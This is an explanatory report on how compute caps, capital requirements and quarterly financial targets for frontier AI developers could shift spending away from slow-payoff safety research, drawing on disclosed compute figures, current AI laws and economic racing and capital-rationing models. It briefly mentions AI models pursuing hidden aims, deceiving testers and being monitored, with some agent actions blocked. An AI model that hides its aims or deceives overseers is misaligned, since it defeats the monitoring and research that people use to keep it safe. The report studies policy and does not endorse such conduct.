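# Compute and capital rules for AI developers and their effect on slow-payoff safety research

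## The rules in question and the research they might affect

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on compute, the processing work done by AI chips, which can be measured in operations, chip-hours or money. Governments that want to regulate these companies are interested in compute because it is scarce and easy to measure. They could also regulate developers' finances, as they already do with banks and publicly traded companies.

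The AI developers subject to these rules also do much of the research into making AI safe. Some of that research protects the next product, while some may produce nothing usable for years. A rule that reduced a developer's compute or money, or made it publish its quarterly results, might lead managers to cut the slow research first. There is very little direct evidence on whether this would happen, so any answer relies on theory, the effects of similar rules in other industries, and what AI developers disclose.

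### One pool of chips

AI developers use compute mainly for capability research, safety research and customer inference. Capability research covers the experiments and training runs that make models more powerful. Safety research is work on ways to keep models from doing harm, either because someone misuses them or because they act against their developer's intentions. Customer inference means running finished models for customers, which is how developers earn money.

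The clearest public figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion (27 percent) went to serving paying customers, and at most $640 million went to free use of its Claude models. The remaining two thirds, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That last sum includes safety research, which Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* put at about 6 percent of research compute in a sample week.

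A year earlier, customers had taken as much as 44 percent of the total. The split can change that fast because Anthropic uses its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes an example at Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres in three US states. Most of the chips there run Claude for customers. In the evening Anthropic switches some of them to training runs, which it pauses during the day when customer traffic picks up again.

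The pool is also roughly fixed in size over a few months. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, it must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the chips. Its customers want more than it can supply, so Anthropic could probably have sold any hour of chip time that goes to a safety experiment. As a rough guide to what that hour could earn, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost seven dollars of revenue, though that is an average and the next chip-hour might earn less.

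### Quick and slow safety work

Quick-payoff safety work helps the current product or the next one, and a manager can soon see whether it works. A misuse filter protects a model already on sale by blocking harmful requests, such as those for help making a pathogen. A pre-release test tells a developer whether the model it is about to launch can do something dangerous. Monitoring is also quick-payoff work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and Soni reported that the company screened every action before an agent carried it out, blocking about one decision in 47,000.

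Slow-payoff safety research is work that researchers expect to yield useful results only after several years or several generations of models. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it is computing and why, in the hope that an inspector could one day catch a model pursuing hidden aims. Other researchers study how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, which means judging work they could not do and may not be able to follow. Theorists look for mathematical conditions under which a trained system would keep to its designers' intentions. These projects have no delivery date, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a year's work has made progress.

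The difference between quick-payoff and slow-payoff research is one of degree, and work can move from one category to the other. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts at a task. They meant it as safety research, a way to convey goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, a payoff that served both safety and sales.

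Safety and capability research overlap often enough to make rules hard to draft. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It doubts that a regulator could separate them, because the company knows far more about its own projects. When Anthropic counted its own compute, it adopted the convention of classifying compute that advanced both aims equally as capability work.

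Safety research also varies in the resources it needs. Some of it depends more on skilled people than on chips, which Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A theorist may need little beyond a salary, while an interpretability team may need to run a large model many thousands of times. A compute shortage would hurt the interpretability team first, but a shortage of money could reduce staff in either kind of research.

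### Three families of rule

Compute rules are either caps or thresholds. A compute cap is a legal maximum on all the compute a developer uses or on the compute for one use, such as training. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin, but it doesn't limit how much a developer can use. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why regulators find compute convenient. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, anyone with access can count the operations, and very few firms make the chips. They also discuss a cap built into the hardware, which would limit how many chips an owner could link together and so how large a model the owner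 could train.

A capital rule either requires a company to hold equity, liquid funds or insurance against losses, or limits how much it may raise or borrow. Banking is the standard example. Basel III, the international accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis, requires a bank to fund at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets with common equity, which is shareholders' money that the bank never has to repay. Losses then fall on shareholders before they reach depositors. An equivalent for AI might require a developer to hold equity or insurance in proportion to the damage its models could do.

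Near-term financial metrics are quarterly or annual results, such as earnings or cash flow, that a rule requires a company to report or meet. US securities law has long required listed companies to publish quarterly accounts. Anthropic's quarterly results drew scrutiny before its shares were on sale. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that this "was not good growth". A stricter rule would set a target, for instance by letting a developer raise new money only while its cash flow was positive.

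### Limits on a total, limits on one use, and reports

What a rule restricts may matter more for safety research than which family the rule belongs to. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 60 to capability research, 10 to safety research and 30 to customers. A law that caps its total at 80 forces it to cut 20 units, some of which could come from safety research. If the law instead caps capability research at 40, the developer keeps all its compute and can sell the 20 spare units to customers or give them to its safety teams. A law that only requires the developer to publish the three figures does not directly change the allocation, although the developer may want to change it once investors and rivals can see the figures.

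Real proposals are less tidy, because someone has to define which uses are restricted. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to inference for outside customers. This nominally restricts research without limiting total compute. But it leaves only 30 percent for all internal work, so safety and capability research would compete for less compute, which is why the group also proposes a minimum share for safety research.

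Limits on using AI models to build their own successors raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined legislation with a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. AI Futures Project's stricter version would limit AI research to models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group would like to exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies found it too easy to exploit. Safety researchers would then be limited to older models too.

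Financial rules differ in the same way. A flat minimum equity requirement constrains the whole company, and a cash-flow target limits everything it spends. A charge on one risky activity makes only that activity more expensive. Quarterly accounts only require the company to report its finances.

### The law in December 2026

The EU and three US states have enacted laws that impose duties on AI developers based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

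| Law | Training compute above which duties begin | Revenue test | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | January 2028 |

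*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, now an old chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At full speed, 1,000 A100s would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and ten years to reach the American one.

A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of society-wide harm. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The state laws require published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use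 revenue only to define a "large frontier developer", so they don't require developers to earn any particular amount.

None of the four laws caps compute or makes a developer hold capital. The federal administration has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*), but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. US export controls come closer to a cap, because restricting sales of advanced chips to China limits the total compute of Chinese developers, but American developers face no such limit.

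Thresholds can still change what a company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a developer has an incentive to keep a model just below the threshold, and that the definition of training compute gives it room to try. It is unclear, for example, whether a failed training run should count. They would rather cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic spends several times that on compute for research and training alone, so it would gain nothing by trimming a safety project to stay under that threshold. The EU's definition also gives developers little reason to trim safety projects, since a recital of the AI Act counts compute from activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which would seem to leave out most safety experiments. Nearly all the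 work these laws require is quick-payoff work, namely evaluations, incident reports, security and audits. If the laws shift safety budgets at all, they will probably shift them toward that work.

Congress is considering several bills and has passed none of them. Hashim and colleagues count three serious ones, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, comes closest to a compute cap, because it would let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, hold companies to bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to count, so CAISI could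 use this power to limit development without restricting customer inference. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Hashim and colleagues mention no capital requirement in any of the three main bills. However, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a company facing such claims would have good reason to build up reserves or buy insurance.

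## Theory: how scarcer compute changes the split between safety and capability

No law now in force caps a frontier developer's compute, so nobody has been able to observe how a developer divides a capped supply between safety and capability. Economists have instead modelled developers racing each other. The model that deals most directly with scarce compute, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), relates the price of compute to what racing developers spend on safety. In this model, more expensive compute can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly making AI safe gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

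### A race between two developers

In the model, developers compete to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between improving the system's performance, which corresponds to capability research, and making it safe. If a developer uses Xₚ units on performance, the performance it achieves is

p = B × Xₚ^β

If it uses Xₛ units on safety, the safety it achieves is

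s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

The three exponents determine most of the results. β measures how well performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer must quadruple its performance compute to double performance. α measures the same thing for safety. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer also does more safety work. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety, and if θ is negative, more capable systems are safer. Jensen and colleagues give driverless cars as a case where θ might be low or negative, because customers are unlikely to buy one that is not both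 capable and safe.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance of all the developers, so two equal developers each have a chance of one half. The winner receives a prize worth 1, provided that nobody causes a disaster. In the main version of the model any developer can cause one independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid it, σ, is found by multiplying together each developer's s/(1 + s). Two developers that each have odds of 4 to 1 would together have a 64 percent chance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

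σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

When a developer adds performance compute, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' combined chance falls by the same amount. Extra safety compute protects everyone's prize, but the developer that adds it pays for all of it. The developers therefore spend less on safety than they would if they could agree on a common plan.

Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. The equations have no simple general solution, so they found the equilibria by computer and accepted a claim if it held for every combination of values they tested. Their claims describe patterns in the model's behaviour, and not all of them have been proved.

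### When dearer compute makes AI safer

The first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price, a higher price raises the chance of avoiding a disaster if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor, c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by c^α. The extra performance compute makes the system more capable, which multiplies those odds by c^(−θβ). The combined effect is c^(α − θβ). If α is larger than θβ, a developer that grows without changing its split becomes safer, and one that shrinks becomes less safe. If θβ is larger, the reverse is true.

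Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1. Suppose also that a rise in the price of compute makes a developer halve the compute it uses for both safety and capability. At θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16 percent. At θ = 1.5, they rise by about 19 percent, because the system becomes so much easier to make safe that this outweighs the loss of half the safety compute.

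Jensen and colleagues reverse this condition in their introduction, saying that more expensive compute helps when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. Their formal claim, scaling equation and worked example all match the version given here.

Whether θ exceeds α/β is unknown. Many experiments show performance rising with compute roughly as the model assumes, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety responds. They cite some safety benchmarks that improve in a similar way, and a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. These results suggest that α and β may be close, but they don't measure θ. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. θ may also differ between kinds of safety work. Overseeing systems that do work people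 cannot follow must get harder as the systems improve, while a filter for harmful requests might even benefit from a more capable model behind it.

### A cap on total compute

Jensen and colleagues vary the price of compute but do not study a cap. The following result for a cap is derived here from their equations, for two identical developers in the main version of the model. It assumes that the cap binds, meaning that each developer would use more compute if the law allowed it.

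A developer with a fixed amount of compute can only choose how to divide it between safety and performance. The split is best for the developer when moving a unit of compute in either direction would gain it nothing.

1. Apart from the compute bill, the payoff can be rewritten as σ(q + d) − d, so the developer wants to make σ(q + d) as large as possible.
2. Using 1 percent more safety compute raises s by α percent. This raises σ by only α/(1 + s) percent, because there is less left to gain when the odds are already good.
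3. Using 1 percent more performance compute raises p by β percent. When the two developers are level, this raises q + d by β/(2 + 4d) percent. It also makes the system harder to make safe, which lowers σ by θβ/(1 + s) percent.
4. Dividing each effect by the amount of compute it took, and setting the two equal, gives the ratio of performance compute to safety compute:

Xₚ/Xₛ = (β/α) × [(1 + s)/(2 + 4d) − θ]

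The same ratio holds when developers face a price but no cap, because the last unit of each kind must then be worth r. A binding cap therefore affects identical developers the same way a price rise does, and the same condition on θ applies. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, 2 + 2d replaces 2 + 4d and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Since the right-hand side grows with s, developers put a larger fraction of their compute into performance when their systems are safer. A cap therefore moves the safety share of total compute and the level of safety in opposite directions. When θ is below α/β, a developer that shrinks without changing its split becomes less safe. As its odds worsen, extra safety work becomes more valuable, so the developer moves some compute from performance to safety. But it never moves enough to restore the old odds, because at those odds the formula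 would give the old split, and the old split with less compute gives worse odds.

The table gives a numerical example with α and β set to 0.5 and d set to zero, so developers lose only the prize in a disaster. Before any rule applies, each developer buys 100 units of compute and uses 20 of them for safety. Under the formula, these amounts imply starting odds of 8 to 1 at θ = 0.5 and 10 to 1 at θ = 1.5. The table also includes a cap on performance compute alone, under which each developer can still buy safety compute at the old price.

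| θ | Rule | Performance compute | Safety compute | Safety share of compute used | Each developer's odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 80 | 20 | 20% | 8.0 to 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | Total capped at 50 | 39 | 11 | 22% | 7.1 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | Performance capped at 40 | 40 | 18 | 31% | 9.1 to 1 | 19% |
| 1.5 | None | 80 | 20 | 20% | 10.0 to 1 | 17% |
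| 1.5 | Total capped at 50 | 41 | 9 | 18% | 11.1 to 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | Performance capped at 40 | 40 | 15 | 27% | 14.6 to 1 | 12% |

At θ = 0.5, the cap on total compute raises safety's share of all compute from 20 to 22 percent but makes a disaster more likely, so a regulator who watched only the share would wrongly think the rule was working. At θ = 1.5, the share falls and a disaster becomes less likely. In both cases, the developer loses about half its safety compute. A total cap is therefore likely to reduce safety research even where it makes the current race safer. That loss matters if, for example, later systems will need the results of that research.

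The cap on performance compute does better than the total cap at both values of θ, although it leaves developers with almost the same performance compute. They buy somewhat less safety compute than before, because a weaker system takes less work to make safe, but they keep most of it. This advantage depends on a regulator being able to tell the two kinds of compute apart, which AI Futures Project doubts. A developer under such a cap would also have a strong reason to relabel capability research as safety research.

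According to the formula, developers would put a larger fraction of any given compute budget into safety if they had more to lose from a disaster. Raising d from zero to 1, so that a developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, cuts the fraction 1/(2 + 4d) from a half to a sixth.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one developer, such as by paying part of its cloud bill. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired, provided that d is above zero. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can stop worrying about them and use its cheap compute for safety. The result would fail if developers valued performance for its own sake as well as for winning. The subsidy must also be very large. Unless θ is low, a small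 subsidy makes a disaster more likely at first, for much the same reason that a lower price for everybody can.

The effect of a moderate subsidy on safety depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one twice as productive at performance research as the other, and halved the price of compute for one or the other. When θ is low, subsidising the weaker developer is safer, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the one behind to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, subsidising the stronger developer is safer, because a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. At the highest values of θ they show, subsidising neither is safest.

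In the model, helping the developer that cares most about safety is the better choice only in some cases. When one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy, helping the cautious developer is safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree strongly enough. It may not be safer if they disagree only a little or if every developer can cause a disaster. When the cautious developer is instead the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to help its rival, because the rival is more likely to cut safety under pressure and a subsidy reduces that pressure.

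A compute cap that exempted one developer should work similarly to a subsidy, since it would also give that developer more compute than its competitors. So a small exemption could do harm even if a large one would do good.

### How many developers, and how dangerous a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also lets developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety, but finds that the effect of limiting those resources depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. Giving every firm more resources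 always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three coauthors work, that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms have room to pursue both safety and capability. She suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A compute cap could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms and lower it in a crowded one.

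This conflicts with the model of Jensen and colleagues, or at least puts the turning point somewhere else. Extending their formula for a capped developer from two identical developers to any larger number changes only the fraction 1/(2 + 4d). The number of developers affects how they split their compute, but whether a cap makes them safer still depends on θ, α and β. So the two models can predict different effects for the same cap in the same industry. The critical number of developers must depend on how much the firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Neither can be observed from outside, so we can't be sure that today's frontier developers are below that number, even though there are only a few of them.

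Two other recent models are less informative about safety spending because the developers in them do not choose it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose only how fast to advance their capabilities. Safety research advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

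Whether the firms race or hold back to the pace of safety research depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and safety research moves at half full speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be an equilibrium. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

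Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. So a compute rule that slowed safety research but left the maximum speed of capability research unchanged would make the firms more likely to race. A total cap would probably slow both, and the result would depend on which it slowed more. Secrecy also matters, because a firm that hides its internal models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

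Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a limit on every developer with restraint by one developer alone. In the model, three developers each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and use the rest to serve customers. Following a scenario from AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this takes them from automated programming to AI better than any human scientist in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. A common limit chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would cut capability research almost to nothing, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If one developer adopts the same limit alone, its two rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

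Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone, because in their model a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the prize for winning. When that prize is small compared with what each developer would keep anyway, a little restraint by one can make the others speed up.

He also tested a rule that raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its total compute. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its developers gain nothing from serving customers, whereas real ones would be reluctant to give up that revenue. The probabilities are also illustrative assumptions, so the gap between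 a common rule and restraint by one developer is more informative than any single figure.

### Time, money and other omissions

Developers in these models differ from real ones in ways that matter for compute and capital rules. Jensen and colleagues make compute the only input, so a cap reduces all safety research, even the theoretical work that in practice needs few chips. Developers in their model can also buy as much compute as they like at the going price, without borrowing or satisfying shareholders, so the model cannot be used directly to study a capital rule or a quarterly target. Finally, safety research in the model never improves performance. If some of it did, as the method behind ChatGPT has, a developer short of compute would have a commercial reason to protect that part.

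They also leave out customer inference. A developer under a total compute cap could keep both safety and capability research going by taking compute from customers and losing revenue, or it could cut both to keep its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes customers as a third use of compute, but it models a single developer under a regulator, without rivals.

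The most serious omission in these models is the time that research takes to pay off. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers make a single choice, and each unit of safety compute improves the odds in the same race. They suggest a version with several periods as future work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model a one-off choice. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses two periods, but its firms choose when to release a system, not what to research. Fudenberg and Koh model the race over time, but safety progress arrives at a steady rate whatever the firms do.

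Gan's models come closest to representing slow-payoff safety research. In them, safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later system less dangerous, so early work is worth more than the same work done late. But each month of research adds to that knowledge immediately, and no project goes three years without a result.

So none of these models can show which safety projects a developer would drop. When the total cap in the table cuts safety compute from 20 units to 11, the 9 lost units could come from misuse filters for the next release or from an interpretability project that is years from being useful, and the equations give the same result either way.

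## Theory: why slow research may be cut first, and when it may not

Economists have several explanations for why managers at ordinary companies cut slow projects before quick ones. Their models are not about AI, but they include factors that the racing models leave out, such as the wait for a result and the difficulty of measuring progress. Some of this reasoning implies that certain limits would not harm slow-payoff safety research, or would even help it.

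### Two projects and a hurdle rate

A hurdle rate is the minimum yearly return a company must expect from a project before funding it. To work out what a later payoff is worth today, managers also divide it by (1 + hurdle rate) once for each year of waiting.

Suppose a developer is considering two safety projects that cost 75 each. The quick one, perhaps a misuse filter, returns 100 after one year. The slow one, perhaps an interpretability project, returns 300 after eight years.

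| Hurdle rate | Quick project's value today | Slow project's value today | Projects worth funding at a cost of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 140 | Both |
| 15% | 87 | 98 | Both |
| 25% | 80 | 50 | Quick only |

The developer would drop the slow project once the hurdle rate passed 19 percent, but would keep the quick one up to 33 percent. Only returns that reach the developer count, such as sales to cautious customers or damages it avoids paying. A developer that funds safety research out of conviction might not apply a hurdle rate to it.

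A limit on money can raise the hurdle rate even if borrowing costs no more than before. Wood (2026), in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, describes firms that have more good projects than they can finance. Such a firm has to turn some projects away, so its hurdle rate rises to whatever level leaves just enough of them to use up the money. Wood also gives a formula for the lowest profit margin at which a firm can keep growing:

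minimum margin = g × k × (1 + f − x) / e

Here g is the yearly growth in sales and k is the investment needed for each extra dollar of annual sales. For each dollar it invests, the firm adds f to its cash reserves and can raise at most x from lenders and new shareholders. It can keep at most a fraction e of its profits.

Capital rules would change f or x. A firm growing by 50 percent a year, with k = 2, f = 0.1, x = 0.9 and e = 1, needs a margin of at least 20 percent. That minimum rises to 50 percent if a rule either limits outside finance to 0.6 of investment or raises f to 0.4. If the firm can't raise its margin, it has to slow its growth to 20 percent. Accountants treat most research as an operating cost, so cancelling a research project raises the margin at once. Established firms mostly invest their own profits, but frontier developers depend far more on outside money. Anthropic raised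 $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

But a shortage of money doesn't always favour the quick project. Suppose the developer has only 75 to spend this year but expects no shortage afterwards. The classic method, from Lorie and Savage (1955), in *Three Problems in Rationing Capital*, ranks projects by present value per dollar of scarce money. At a normal discount rate of 10 percent, the slow project is worth 1.87 per dollar and the quick one 1.21, so the developer should keep the slow one. The quick project is the better choice only if the shortage lasts, because the 100 it returns after a year can then pay for projects that the developer would otherwise turn away. If those earn more than 17 percent a year, the 100 grows to over 300 by the eighth year.

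The new hurdle rate depends on which other projects are waiting for money, so a regulator can't work it out from the text of a rule. *Equivalent Mathematical Programming Models of Pure Capital Rationing* (Bradley and Frey, 1978) quotes the economist Jack Hirshleifer's observation that the right rate "cannot be discovered until the solution is attained".

A compute cap has a different effect in this example. The developer can't use a quick project's earnings to buy more chips than the cap allows. If the cap is equally tight every year, it makes chip time more valuable in every year, and the hurdle rate need not change. Suppose this adds a third to the cost of both projects, so that each costs 100. At a 10 percent hurdle rate, the quick project is worth 91, so the developer drops it but keeps the slow one, which is worth 140. Quick work that saves compute, for instance by making models cheaper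 to run, would be an exception, because the cap would also make its results more valuable. The hurdle-rate argument is therefore mainly an objection to lasting limits on money.

It is also unclear how much a shortage of money contributes to firms' high hurdle rates. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues surveyed chief financial officers for *Why do firms use high discount rates?* (2016) and linked high rates to shortages of managers and staff. The average rate was 15 percent when finance cost about 8 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*. According to CFA Institute's *Why do firms use high discount rates* (2017), firms that were short of money used rates closer to their cost of finance, which is hard to reconcile with Wood's theory. Hurdle rates also change slowly. In data that Wood cites from about 1,300 firms, a one-point rise in the cost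 of capital had almost no effect on hurdle rates for a couple of years and raised them by 0.7 points after twelve years. A rule that only raised the cost of capital might therefore take years to affect research, whereas a hard limit on the amount of capital could force cuts immediately.

### Work that is hard to measure

Managers may also neglect slow research because nobody can tell how well it is going. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Its example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

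In the model, the worker divides one supply of attention among the tasks, and an extra hour is equally tiring on any of them. On a fixed wage, the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. If the employer offers a bonus for the measurable task, the worker loses part of that bonus with every hour spent on the other task, and so gives all their attention to the measurable one. If the other task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even when the employer can measure the measurable task perfectly.

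A financial target could have the same effect inside an AI developer. If a rule lets a company raise new money only while its cash flow is positive, its executives will probably judge each department by how much cash it brings in or uses. An interpretability team would use cash every quarter and bring in none. Voluntary targets raise a similar problem. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between fast growth and high margins as a multitask problem, in which managers respond to whichever measure stock market investors are watching, and slow safety research improves neither for years.

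Measurement could also shift safety budgets toward the tests and reports that a law requires, because a regulator can easily check them. AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness in its proposal to limit the risk a developer may create each month. Companies would have good reason to keep near-term risk low, but perhaps not enough to fund long-run safety research.

The effect is weaker if doing one task makes the other easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for the first task can then increase work on the second. Researchers who test every new model for deception, for example, might collect data that an interpretability project needs. The model also suggests giving the measurable tasks to some employees and the unmeasurable ones to others. A developer could do this by giving slow research its own staff on fixed salaries and a budget that didn't depend on quarterly results. But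 the executives who set that budget would still have a target to meet for the whole company.

### Earnings and the share price

Companies that publish quarterly results are often said to sacrifice the future to please investors. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that managers may do this even when investors see through it, which counters an old objection that such investors would mark the shares down.

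In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for example by cancelling a profitable investment. Investors can't observe how much managers have shifted, but they know managers are tempted, so they assume some inflation and subtract it from reported earnings. If a manager didn't inflate earnings, investors would still make the deduction, and the company would look worse than it was. Everybody would be better off if no manager inflated earnings and investors subtracted nothing, but then each manager could gain by inflating them.

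Managers stop inflating earnings when the cost next year outweighs the benefit to this year's share price. This gives the hurdle rate h that they apply in practice:

1 + h = (1 + i)/(1 − m) × (1 + m × w/i)

The return that shareholders require is i, and m is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell this year. The weight w measures how much an extra dollar of earnings now raises investors' forecast for each later year. If m is zero, h equals i and managers make the right choices. Suppose i is 10 percent, m is 5 percent and w is 0.1, so that each extra dollar of earnings adds a dollar to the company's market value. The hurdle rate h is then about 22 percent. If managers applied that rate for all eight years of the slow project, its value would fall to 63 and they would cancel it. The model covers only trade-offs between one year and the next, so compounding the rate over eight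 years is an extra assumption. It is reasonable if managers expect the same pressure every year.

The pressure should be weaker at a company whose future is hard to predict from its current earnings. Stein's example is a biotechnology start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet. Frontier developers differ because they already have large sales from which investors can forecast. The pressure increases when a company has little spare cash, because it may soon have to sell new shares and will want a high price for them. A capital requirement could therefore make managers more short-sighted while the company is raising the money.

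Stein expects managers to protect spending that investors can easily identify as investment, such as a new factory. By that logic, data centres are safer from cuts than research, and slow safety research is especially vulnerable if the accounts combine it with other spending. Listing it separately would help investors recognise a cut, but Stein gives an example where this may not have been enough. In 1985, new accounting standards made the chip maker Analog Devices deduct the losses of young technology firms it had backed from its own profits. It reported those losses on a separate line, but its new investments in such firms still fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. The company may have had other reasons for the cut.

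### Projects that a crisis could interrupt

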